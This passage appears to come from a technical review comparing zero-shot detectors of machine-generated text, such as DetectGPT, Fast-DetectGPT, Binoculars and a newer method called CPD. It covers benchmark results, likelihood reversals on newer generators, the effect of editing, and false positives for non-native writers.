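Another study from December 2023 appears to show the threshold beating DetectGPT, but it didn't use a surrogate. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, GPT-2 XL both wrote and scored the machine texts. The paper defines the entropy of a topic as the model's average next-token entropy over texts on it, and compares detectors on four collections:

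| | Python code | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | 2.01 | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| AUROC, average log-likelihood | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, DetectGPT | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Both methods improved as topic entropy rose. Zhang and colleagues argue that a writer has less freedom on a low-entropy topic, so people and machines write more alike. They also found that scores varied more within such topics, which makes a gap between human and machine scores harder to detect. The explanation is plausible, but four collections are too few to establish a general rule, and code differs from prose in many ways besides entropy.

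The likelihood figures for prose match those in the original DetectGPT paper to within about 0.02. The DetectGPT figures do not: Mitchell and colleagues reported 0.99 for GPT-2 on all three kinds of prose, using 100 rewrites. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many rewrites lie behind their main comparison, but an appendix compares one with ten. It gives the share of machine texts that each method missed when it correctly passed 95% of the human ones:

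| Method | Python code | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 79% | 60% | 52% | 26% |
| DetectGPT, one rewrite | 92% | 82% | 74% | 68% |
| DetectGPT, ten rewrites | 49% | 36% | 27% | 16% |

DetectGPT lost to the threshold on every topic with one rewrite and beat it on every topic with ten, so the main comparison probably used one rewrite or very few. A weaker rewriter would also have lowered DetectGPT's scores, as Su and colleagues found. The result on GPT-2 XL is a reason to avoid running DetectGPT with few rewrites or a weak rewriter, but it is little evidence against the full method.

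Another part of the study gives stronger evidence against the idea that rewrites remove the effect of topic. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.98 when Zhang and colleagues compared human stories with machine-written code, but only 0.35 when they compared human code with machine-written stories. DetectGPT scored 0.87 and 0.34, so its baseline did not help in the second case. Using more rewrites didn't help either. With Llama-30B, the AUROC in that case was 0.37 with one rewrite and 0.29 with ten.

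A likely reason is that T5 is poor at filling gaps in code. Its rewrites would then be much less probable than the original program, even when a person wrote that program. Mitchell and colleagues found that one threshold worked for four collections, but this may not hold for text that the rewriting model handles badly.

### Tests on newer models

More recent comparisons have changed the picture again. Chen and Khisti used GPT-2 Large to score text from 12 generators, with 150 human and 150 machine texts from each of three collections (news, Wikipedia and stories) and 100 rewrites for DetectGPT. These are some of the average AUROCs:

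| Source of the machine text | Average log-likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Rewriting improved detection where the threshold was weak but worsened it where the threshold was strong. The two Llama models on which the threshold won also resemble the ChatGPT of 2023 in that low entropy was a good sign of their text. On the three commercial models, DetectGPT averaged 0.65 against the threshold's 0.58, but neither would be accurate enough to be of much use to a teacher.

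Chen and Khisti's own detector did better on these three models, with an average of 0.78. It sorts tokens into six or seven levels of surprise and counts how often one level follows another. Machine text tends to return to a very predictable token right after a surprising one, and this pattern can remain even when human and machine text have the same average likelihood. But the detector needs reference collections of human and machine writing, which in these tests contained 300 texts each.

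In *FIBER*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the same detectors on old and new texts, which is the most direct check on whether the chatbots or the software caused the reversal. The old texts were those by ChatGPT and GPT-4 from the Fast-DetectGPT paper. The new collection has 16,000 human texts and the same number of machine texts, written by two open models (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B) and two commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5). The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

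| Texts | Average log-likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2023 | 77% | 63% | 84% |
| New collection, all texts | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| Scientific writing | 75% | 66% | 62% |
| Stories | 58% | 72% | 64% |
| News | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 57% | 54% | 59% |

The likelihood threshold still led on the old texts but not on the new ones. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds for the old texts using the test labels, which inflates the figures for all three methods. The change was especially large on stories: in 2023 raw likelihood was far ahead of DetectGPT on GPT-4's stories, but DetectGPT leads by 14 percentage points on the new ones. The likelihood threshold still wins on scientific writing, so the ranking of the methods on one kind of text is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

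Two further papers tested detection on text from the same six older chatbots. On single sentences from essays, *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.78 for raw likelihood and 0.71 for DetectGPT, though DetectGPT was slightly ahead on Claude's text. In one test in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, DetectGPT averaged 0.51, which is close to chance. The paper's calibration method raised this to 0.92, which suggests that DetectGPT's usual way of combining the scores had lost useful information.

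DetectGPT's largest advantage over raw likelihood is on text from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On three sets of this text, Fu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.68, 0.58 and 0.51 for DetectGPT, and 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33 for raw likelihood. A detector that flagged low likelihood instead of high would have scored 0.68, 0.65 and 0.67, at least as well as DetectGPT, but its user would have needed to know in advance that the model's text tends to have lower likelihood than human text.

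## When machine text scores as less likely than human text

Raw likelihood was lower for DeepSeek-R1's text than for human text, the reverse of what likelihood-based detection assumes. Whether subtracting a baseline corrects such a reversal depends on why the machine text is unlikely.

Fast-DetectGPT adds a passage's entropy to its log-likelihood. Before it divides by the spread, the average gap between machine and human text is therefore

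$$(\bar\ell_{\text{machine}}-\bar\ell_{\text{human}})+(\bar H_{\text{machine}}-\bar H_{\text{human}})$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-likelihood and $\bar H$ the average entropy. If the first difference is negative, the subtraction can correct it only when the scoring model expected more surprise along the machine text than along the human text. Here are two invented machine texts with the same likelihood:

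| Text | Observed average | Expected average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Machine, open-ended contexts | −3.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| Machine, odd word choices | −3.0 | −2.9 | −0.1 |

Subtraction puts the first machine text above the human one and leaves the second below it. *DetectZoo* reports something like the first case. On news articles, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Qwen2-7B. Fast-DetectGPT reached about 0.60 for both, which corrects the direction but is still poor. Tang and colleagues found both cases in November 2026 and proposed a score that worked in both.

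### Three test collections

Tang and colleagues compared unedited human and machine texts from three collections. GEN, from *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), uses only open models. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial models and covers eight languages, but the main comparison includes only English. HART, from *Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025), also contains edited drafts.

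| Collection | Kinds of text | Generators | Texts of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers, stories | Gemma 3 (12B, 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 2,000 |
| DetectRL-X | Academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, web text, search-engine marketing | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen-Max | 6,000 |
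| HART | Student essays, paper introductions, stories, news | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B | 2,000 |

Falcon-7B scored up to 1,024 tokens of every text without seeing the prompt. Binoculars and the standard version of Fast-DetectGPT also used Falcon-7B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues fixed in advance which end of each score should indicate a machine. These are the AUROCs:

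| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Falcon-7B alone | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, two models | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of subtracting the expected value from the likelihood, because the same model supplies both. Subtraction helped a great deal on DetectRL-X and HART, where raw likelihood already rated machine text as more likely than human text, but had no effect on GEN, where it did not. Using a second model changed this pattern little. TempTest, which is nearly equivalent to the one-model version of Fast-DetectGPT, scored within about 0.01 of that version on all three collections.

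In the original DetectRL-X tests, Fast-DetectGPT did worse than raw likelihood when all eight languages were mixed together. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 54 for Fast-DetectGPT, 67 for raw likelihood and 76 for Binoculars. So the subtraction that helped on the English texts doesn't help on every mixture from the same collection.

### Reversals that depend on the generator

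The 0.43 for GEN is close to the average of eight very different results. Each row below compares about 250 texts from one model with human texts from the same prompts.

| Generator | Average log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 0.26 |
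| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.58 |

GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are two sizes of the same open OpenAI model. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.028 on the smaller and 0.783 on the larger. Flagging low likelihood instead would give an AUROC of 0.97 on the smaller model but only 0.22 on the larger. A teacher who knew that a student had used GPT-OSS, but not which size, would not know whether to flag high or low likelihood. Fast-DetectGPT raised the smaller model's figure to 0.26, still far below chance, and did worse than likelihood on both Gemma models.

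In all four families, the smaller model's text scored lower relative to human text than the larger model's. Tang and colleagues don't explain this. The usual trouble with plain sampling, in which one odd word leads to another, is an unlikely cause because Shan and colleagues generated the texts at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. In their own measurements of style, a simple classifier using 14 features, such as word variety, punctuation and sentence length, distinguished GPT-OSS-20B's texts from human ones 99% of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B's only 79% of the time. The most useful features for the smaller model were word variety and the share of punctuation. Its text may therefore be improbable because its vocabulary or formatting is unusual, but nobody has tested this.

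Across GEN as a whole, the machine texts repeated words much less than the human texts, and their average share of distinct words was two standard deviations higher. Repeated words are easy to predict, so having fewer of them might lower a text's score. But greater variety can't be enough to make machine text score below human text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) also found that machine text used more varied verbs and compressed less well than human text, yet its perplexity under GPT-2 was lower, at 30 against 40.

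The result also depends on the scoring model. When Tang and colleagues scored the same GEN texts with other models, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.37 with GPT-Neo-2.7B and 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B. Machine text can therefore score as less likely than human text under one model and slightly more likely under another.

### Reversed texts and reversed scores

An AUROC below 0.5 can also come from a mistake in the evaluation. Binoculars gives machine text a low ratio, while most software for computing AUROC assumes that high values indicate the class to be detected. Entering the ratio without changing its sign therefore gives one minus the true AUROC. This mistake can't explain the GPT-OSS result, because the same score with the same sign gave 0.03 on one model and 0.78 on the other.

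Creanga and Dinu's result for Binoculars could well be a sign error rather than a real reversal. They report an AUROC of 0.217 on M4, a collection in which most of the machine text came from the model BLOOMZ, but they don't state which direction they used. If they left the sign unchanged, the correct figure is 0.783. The machine text in their sample had lower perplexity, so raw likelihood ran in the usual direction, which supports this explanation. This isn't proof, because Binoculars also depends on the expected surprise and did worse than raw likelihood on both Gemma models in GEN. The accuracy of 50.3% doesn't settle the question either, since a threshold that put nearly every text on the same side would give about that figure whichever way the score ran. The 0.217 shouldn't count as evidence of a reversal until someone reruns the test with a stated sign.

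Entropy scores need care because researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy indicates machine text. In *C-HAT-Bench*, entropy had AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.40 in all eleven conditions, while raw likelihood had 0.63 to 0.76. Entropy's consistently low AUROCs suggest that the benchmark treated high entropy as the sign of machine text when low entropy was the better sign. If so, machine text had both higher likelihood and lower entropy, and adding entropy to log-likelihood should shrink the gap between the human and machine averages. Fast-DetectGPT did score slightly lower than raw likelihood on the benchmark's continuations of human openings, at 0.73 against 0.74.

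### Measuring what earlier text adds

Tang and colleagues' method, **Context Perturbation Discrepancy** (CPD), leaves the passage unchanged and varies how much of it the scoring model uses. The model scores each token twice, once given all the preceding tokens and once given only the last $k$. The standard setting is $k=1$, so the short context is just the preceding token. In a story about a lost puppy, "collar" is far more probable given the whole story so far than given only the word "the", while a word such as "first" may be about as probable either way.

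Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ given the full context, and $q_i(v)$ its probability given the short one. The log-probability that the earlier text adds to $v$, which can be called its gain, is

$$\Delta_i(v)=\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

Raw gains are hard to compare, because some positions depend on earlier text much more than others. CPD therefore subtracts the gain that the model would expect if it drew the next token itself:

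$$\mu_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. The deviation of the observed token is $\delta_i=\Delta_i(x_i)-\mu_i$.

Suppose that three tokens are possible at a position, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Full context | Short context | Gain | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
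| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.10 | +0.60 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | −2.11 |

The expected gain is $0.6\times1.10+0.3\times0-0.1\times1.61\approx0.50$. The earlier text left the second token's probability unchanged, so its gain is 0. This is below the expected gain, so the token counts as evidence against a machine author.

For the whole passage, CPD adds up the deviations and divides by the expected spread:

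$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\frac{\sum_i\left(\Delta_i(x_i)-\mu_i\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p_i}\left[\Delta_i(v)\right]}}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero. A high score indicates a machine. At the position in the table, the standard deviation of the gain is 0.86. Over 100 such positions, a writer who chose among the three tokens with the model's own probabilities would score 0 on average, and one who chose them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time would average about 2.2.

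More generally, if a writer picks tokens from a distribution $r_i$, the expected deviation is

$$\sum_v\left(r_i(v)-p_i(v)\right)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

It is positive when the writer tends to choose words that gain more probability from the earlier text than the model predicts. The formula doesn't explain why a machine would choose such words, and Tang and colleagues rely on experiments for that.

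CPD can distinguish words that Fast-DetectGPT scores the same. For example, if two words each have a probability of 0.4 in full context, Fast-DetectGPT gives them the same value. But if their short-context probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, their gains are +1.39 and −0.56.

CPD had AUROCs of 0.94 on GEN, 0.92 on DetectRL-X and 0.98 on HART, compared with 0.69, 0.73 and 0.94 for the best of seven rival methods on each. With 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, it caught 80%, 66% and 93% of the machine texts. Its scores separated machine from human text in the right direction for all eight GEN generators, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 on seven of them. On the eighth, GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC was 0.78 and it caught only 37% of texts. NTS, a detector that measures how strongly a text's probabilities respond to a change of temperature, did better on that generator, with an AUROC of 0.85 and 60% of texts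 caught.

Tang and colleagues also chose one threshold, 2.06, on separate GEN texts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. This threshold wrongly flagged 3.8%, 7.0% and 3.5% of human texts on the three test sets. A Fast-DetectGPT threshold chosen the same way flagged 25% of the human texts in DetectRL-X, and one for Binoculars flagged 30%.

### Why the subtraction works here

To test the subtraction by itself, Tang and colleagues averaged the gains over each passage with and without it. They also split the deviation into two parts. The first is Fast-DetectGPT's numerator, the full-context log-probability minus its expected value. The second is the short-context counterpart:

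$$\delta_i=\left(\log p_i(x_i)-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)\right)-\left(\log q_i(x_i)-\sum_v p_i(v)\log q_i(v)\right)$$

| Score, averaged per token | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, nothing subtracted | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gain minus expected gain | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Full-context part alone | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Short-context part alone, sign reversed | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

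Subtracting the expected gain raised AUROC by between 0.15 and 0.27. Tang and colleagues also report larger improvements, of 0.33 to 0.36, from a comparison that divides the total by the expected spread both with and without the subtraction. That comparison exaggerates the benefit because gains are positive on average, so without the subtraction a long passage gets a high score merely for being long. Dividing by the spread instead of by the square root of the length changed AUROC by less than 0.001 in all three collections, so nearly all the improvement comes from the subtraction.

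On GEN, subtracting an expected value from the full-context likelihood left the signal reversed, but subtracting one from the gain produced an excellent detector. The quantity a detector starts with therefore matters as much as the subtraction. Subtracting one likelihood from another is not enough either. Baidya and colleagues subtracted a small model's log-likelihood from a large model's, with no expected value, and got AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.69 on their two collections.

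The relative contribution of the two parts of the deviation varied by collection. On GEN, nearly all the information came from the short context, while on HART most of it came from the full context. On DetectRL-X, each part reached only 0.72 alone, but the two reached 0.92 together. Combining them increased the gap between the human and machine averages from about 0.13 to about 0.26. It also reduced the variation among texts of the same kind, because some of that variation was common to both parts and cancelled.

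In a further test, Tang and colleagues replaced the prediction after the preceding token with a single distribution for every position, the average of Falcon-7B's predictions over separate GEN texts, which roughly describes how common each token is in general. AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.98. Most of the benefit of the short context therefore seems to come from accounting for how common a word is in general, and knowing the preceding word adds a little more. On GEN, the part based on this fixed distribution had an AUROC of 0.92 alone, meaning that the machine texts used rarer words than Falcon-7B predicted. That would explain why they had low likelihood and why Fast-DetectGPT did not correct it. A rare word that suits the subject lowers a text's likelihood, but under CPD it can count as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

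Lengthening the short context from $k = 1$ to $k = 8$ lowered AUROC on the three test sets from 0.94 to 0.88, from 0.91 to 0.86, and from 0.98 to 0.95.

### Edited drafts

Editing can also cause reversals. HART includes human drafts that a chatbot polished or reorganised, and machine drafts that a chatbot, a commercial tool or a person rewrote to sound more human. The first three rows below label each text by who wrote the draft, while the last row groups the same texts by the kind of wording in the final version.

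| Comparison | Average log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human drafts and all machine drafts | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unedited human drafts and humanised machine drafts | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Machine-edited human drafts and humanised machine drafts | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Human wording and machine wording | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

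Raw likelihood depends mostly on the final wording. When a chatbot polishes a person's draft, the text becomes more predictable, and when a machine's draft is humanised, it becomes less predictable, which is why the third row shows a strong reversal. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars reduce that reversal but don't remove it. CPD's score depends instead on whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, and CPD was the worst of the eight detectors at telling human wording from machine wording.

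In the original HART study, Bao and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.47 for perplexity and 0.71 for both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on the comparison in the first row, which provides an outside check on these familiar methods. Their own method also tries to discount the wording. They had a language model restate each text in plain language, scored both versions, and combined the two scores, which gave an AUROC of 0.855.

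Detection rates vary with who or what humanised the text. On texts of similar length, with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, CPD caught 87% of the machine drafts that chatbots had rewritten but only 46% of those that the commercial tool had rewritten. It caught 69% of the 101 drafts that people had rewritten, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 80%.

CPD also weakens as a chatbot edits more of a human draft. Tang and colleagues compared 936 human drafts from GEN, before and after chatbot editing, with the same set of machine texts. The AUROC was 0.94 for the original drafts, 0.88 when the chatbot had changed 20 to 40% of the text, and 0.78 at 60 to 80%. All seven rival methods scored below 0.5 at that highest level. On DetectRL-X, where a chatbot reworked machine drafts, CPD caught 66% of the drafts before reworking, 99.9% after expansion, 54% after condensing and 45% after polishing.

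### Where the method weakens

CPD works best with a base model. On GEN, its AUROC was 0.92 with GPT-Neo-2.7B or Llama-2-7B as the scoring model and 0.87 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.80 with Falcon-7B-Instruct. With the base version of Falcon, human texts scored an average of 0.06, almost exactly the theoretical value for a writer whose word choices match the model's predictions. With the instruction-tuned version, they averaged 1.49, while machine texts stayed at about 4.6. The tuned model predicts human writing less well, which moves the human scores closer to the machine scores.

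CPD's advantage over TempTest nearly disappears outside English. Across the other seven languages in DetectRL-X, its average AUROC was only 0.005 higher, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.65 in Arabic and 0.68 in Russian. With the threshold chosen on English texts, CPD wrongly flagged 11.8% of human-written Spanish texts and caught just 21% of machine-generated Russian texts. All these tests used Falcon-7B as the scoring model, so a model with a better command of the language might do better.

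Small changes to spelling also make machine text harder to detect. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, randomly deleting characters reduced the share of machine texts caught on DetectRL-X from 66% to 21%, and inserting ordinary characters reduced it to 31%. Inserting invisible characters raised it to 74%. Short passages are also harder to detect. Averaged over the three collections, CPD caught 40% of machine texts from their first 64 tokens and 80% from their first 256.

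The extra pass over the text adds relatively little time. CPD took 0.18 seconds per text on one graphics processor, compared with 0.11 for raw likelihood and 0.23 for the two-model version of Fast-DetectGPT.

So far, all the results for CPD appear to come from Tang and colleagues, who tested no generator newer than 2025. Shan and colleagues' classifier distinguished human writing from Gemini 3 Flash's text with 82% accuracy and from GPT-5.4 mini's with 79%, so newer models' writing still differs from human writing in style, but that test did not use likelihood.

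## Human writers, edited text and the choice of threshold

A teacher who checks one essay needs a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC may still have no threshold that catches much machine text while rarely flagging human writers. Comparing likelihood with a baseline can prevent some false positives. How much it helps depends heavily on the threshold, who wrote the text and how much of it a machine wrote.

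### What AUROC hides

AUROC gives every pair of a human and a machine text the same weight, so a few badly scored human texts barely affect it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 human texts score higher than every machine text and the other 990 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one machine text also flags those 10 human texts. The detector's recall is therefore zero at any false-positive rate below 1%.

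When Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars, they found that a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at low false-positive rates. On student essays scored with Llama 2, raw perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99. Its recall was 98% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 90% at 1% and only 42% at 0.01%, where Binoculars with the same family of models still caught 99%. Improving on a baseline can therefore matter a great deal even when its AUROC is almost perfect. Binoculars can have the same problem. With two other choices of scoring models, its AUROC was 0.9968 both times, but its recall at the 0.01% rate was 21% with one and 0.3% with the other.

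Rates this low are also hard to measure. A rate of 0.01% means one false flag in 10,000 human texts, but the news collection contained only 2,500, so the detector could meet that rate only by flagging none of them. If a detector flags none of $n$ human texts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), which is 0.12% here.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* gives recall at several less extreme rates:

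| False-positive rate | Mean log-rank | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 55% | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 78% | 38% | 77% | 89% |
| 1% | 62% | 10% | 64% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 46% | 6% | 51% | 70% |

DetectGPT becomes nearly useless at 1%. Fast-DetectGPT does about as well as log-rank, which has no baseline, until the limit is very strict.

In tests on stories, Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 1% and 98% at 10%. GPT-4's texts were harder to detect, and catching 89% of them required a false-positive rate just under 10%. The test included about 150 human stories, so one or two of them determine the threshold for a 1% rate, and the 87% is therefore a rough figure. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 80% for ChatGPT's text at the same rate.

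### How many flags are false

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It correctly flags 80 essays and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 human ones, so 36% of the students whose essays it flags wrote their own work.

In general, with $\pi$ for the share of machine-written essays, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the odds that a flagged essay is machine-written are

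$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The example gives $\frac{1}{9}\times 16$, or 16 to 9. Because $F$ is in the denominator, the gain from a stricter threshold usually outweighs the loss. At the rates that Bao and colleagues measured on ChatGPT's stories, a teacher with 100 machine texts among 1,000 would get 87 correct flags and 9 false ones at the stricter threshold. The looser threshold would give 98 correct flags and 90 false ones, so catching 11 more machine texts would mean wrongly accusing 81 more people.

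At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because people keep their writing habits from one essay to the next. Most students would then have a lower risk than this figure suggests, but a few would be flagged repeatedly, and a second flag would add little evidence that the first was correct.

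### Thresholds and new generators

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of fixed thresholds using *RAID*, a collection from which several later studies took their prompts and human texts. It contains about 15,000 human texts in eight genres and about 509,000 machine texts from 11 models, not counting deliberately altered versions. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts, then measured how much machine text it caught. GLTR, which uses word ranks, has no baseline.

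| Source of the machine text | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 74% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 75% | 81% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, base model | 49% | 58% | 62% |
| MPT-30B, chat version | 53% | 57% | 71% |
| MPT-30B, base model | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| All 11 models | 63% | 74% | 80% |

Both scores with a baseline did better than GLTR in every row, but their recall still halved from ChatGPT to the MPT base model. Generation settings made a larger difference. On news articles, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's greedy text but only 0.1% of the text Mistral generated by plain sampling with a repetition penalty, which makes words already used less likely to appear again. Fast-DetectGPT likewise went from 100% on GPT-4 to zero on MPT. The penalty makes a model use fewer of the words it rates most probable, which these detectors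 rely on to identify machine text. Across all settings, the MPT base model's text had a mean perplexity of 67 under GPT-2 XL, compared with 21 for the human texts.

A change of model version can have a similar effect. Binoculars' fixed threshold had caught 90% of GPT-4's replies to instructions in a large collection. In March 2024, Hans and colleagues used instructions from that collection to generate 129 new replies each with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The same threshold caught 97% of Gemini's replies but 42% of GPT-4's.

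A teacher might limit false flags to 5% to protect students, even if the detector then misses some machine texts. But the limit is an average over genres, so it does not protect every group of students equally. With eight genres of equal size, a detector could flag 40% of the human-written recipes and no other human text and still meet the limit. A threshold near 0.1 suited DetectGPT on four collections, but with only one generator. CPD's threshold, set on English texts, wrongly flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish. Very strict limits may also be impossible to meet, as Dugan and colleagues could not get Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate below 0.88%. They oppose any disciplinary use of detectors, partly because false positives remain a problem for non-native writers.

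### Non-native writers

That concern goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven public detectors on 91 human essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. Only two TOEFL essays were not flagged by any detector.

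The two groups differed in age and task as well as native language, so the comparison alone can't show what caused the gap. Liang and colleagues found stronger evidence by having ChatGPT revise the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. The average share flagged fell to 12%, even though ChatGPT had helped write every essay. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were evidently responding much more to word choice than to authorship.

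The study was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. It did not test DetectGPT, so it is evidence against raw perplexity and the trained classifiers of the time, not against methods that compare a score with a baseline. Turnitin later reported that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper describes anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI text, but nobody seems to have shown that such writing has low perplexity.

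It is unclear even in theory whether a baseline should reduce false positives for language learners. If simple sentences make simple words more probable under the scoring model, the expected likelihood rises along with the observed likelihood, and the two increases cancel. But a careful learner may choose the safest word wherever there is a choice. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use this same pattern to identify machine text, so adjusting for the expected likelihood does not remove it.

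Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for corrections. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, both as first written and after someone had corrected the grammar. About one essay in 300 was a false positive, which is far better than the TOEFL figures. Neither grammatical mistakes nor their correction made much difference to Binoculars. The test included no native writers for comparison, so it can't rule out a smaller gap between native and non-native writers.

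The largest study is more recent. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with the version that a native-speaking editor had returned. The texts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs Jeong. Pairing removes differences of topic and author, and manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text. These are the shares of those earlier manuscripts that detectors flagged with their standard settings:

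| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mean log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Much of the baselines' apparent success in the table probably reflects where each threshold happened to lie. A detector that flags every manuscript has a threshold unsuited to academic prose, however well it ranks texts. One that flags none may be accurate or may flag very little of any text, and a collection of human manuscripts can't show which. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had almost identical AUROCs in the tests by Tang and colleagues, so a difference of 25 percentage points between them is more likely to come from their thresholds than from how well they separate human from machine-generated text.

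Fast-DetectGPT's false flags rose by 6.4 percentage points after editing by a native speaker, though they should have fallen if unidiomatic English had caused them. On the same documents, the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Park and colleagues also found that scores tended to shift more when the editor had changed more. Polished academic English may therefore be as risky for some writers as a limited vocabulary is for others. Length does not reliably protect writers either, since the median manuscript in the whole collection had 950 words, well above Turnitin's minimum.

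### Memorised text

Binoculars also misclassifies some of the best-known human writing. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and three were classified as machine-written because they fell below the threshold of 0.901: the US Constitution (0.76), Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech (0.81) and an excerpt from the *Cosmos* series (0.85). Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" narrowly passed as human at 0.92, while an unreleased Dylan song scored 1.01. The first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* scored 0.99 despite its fame.

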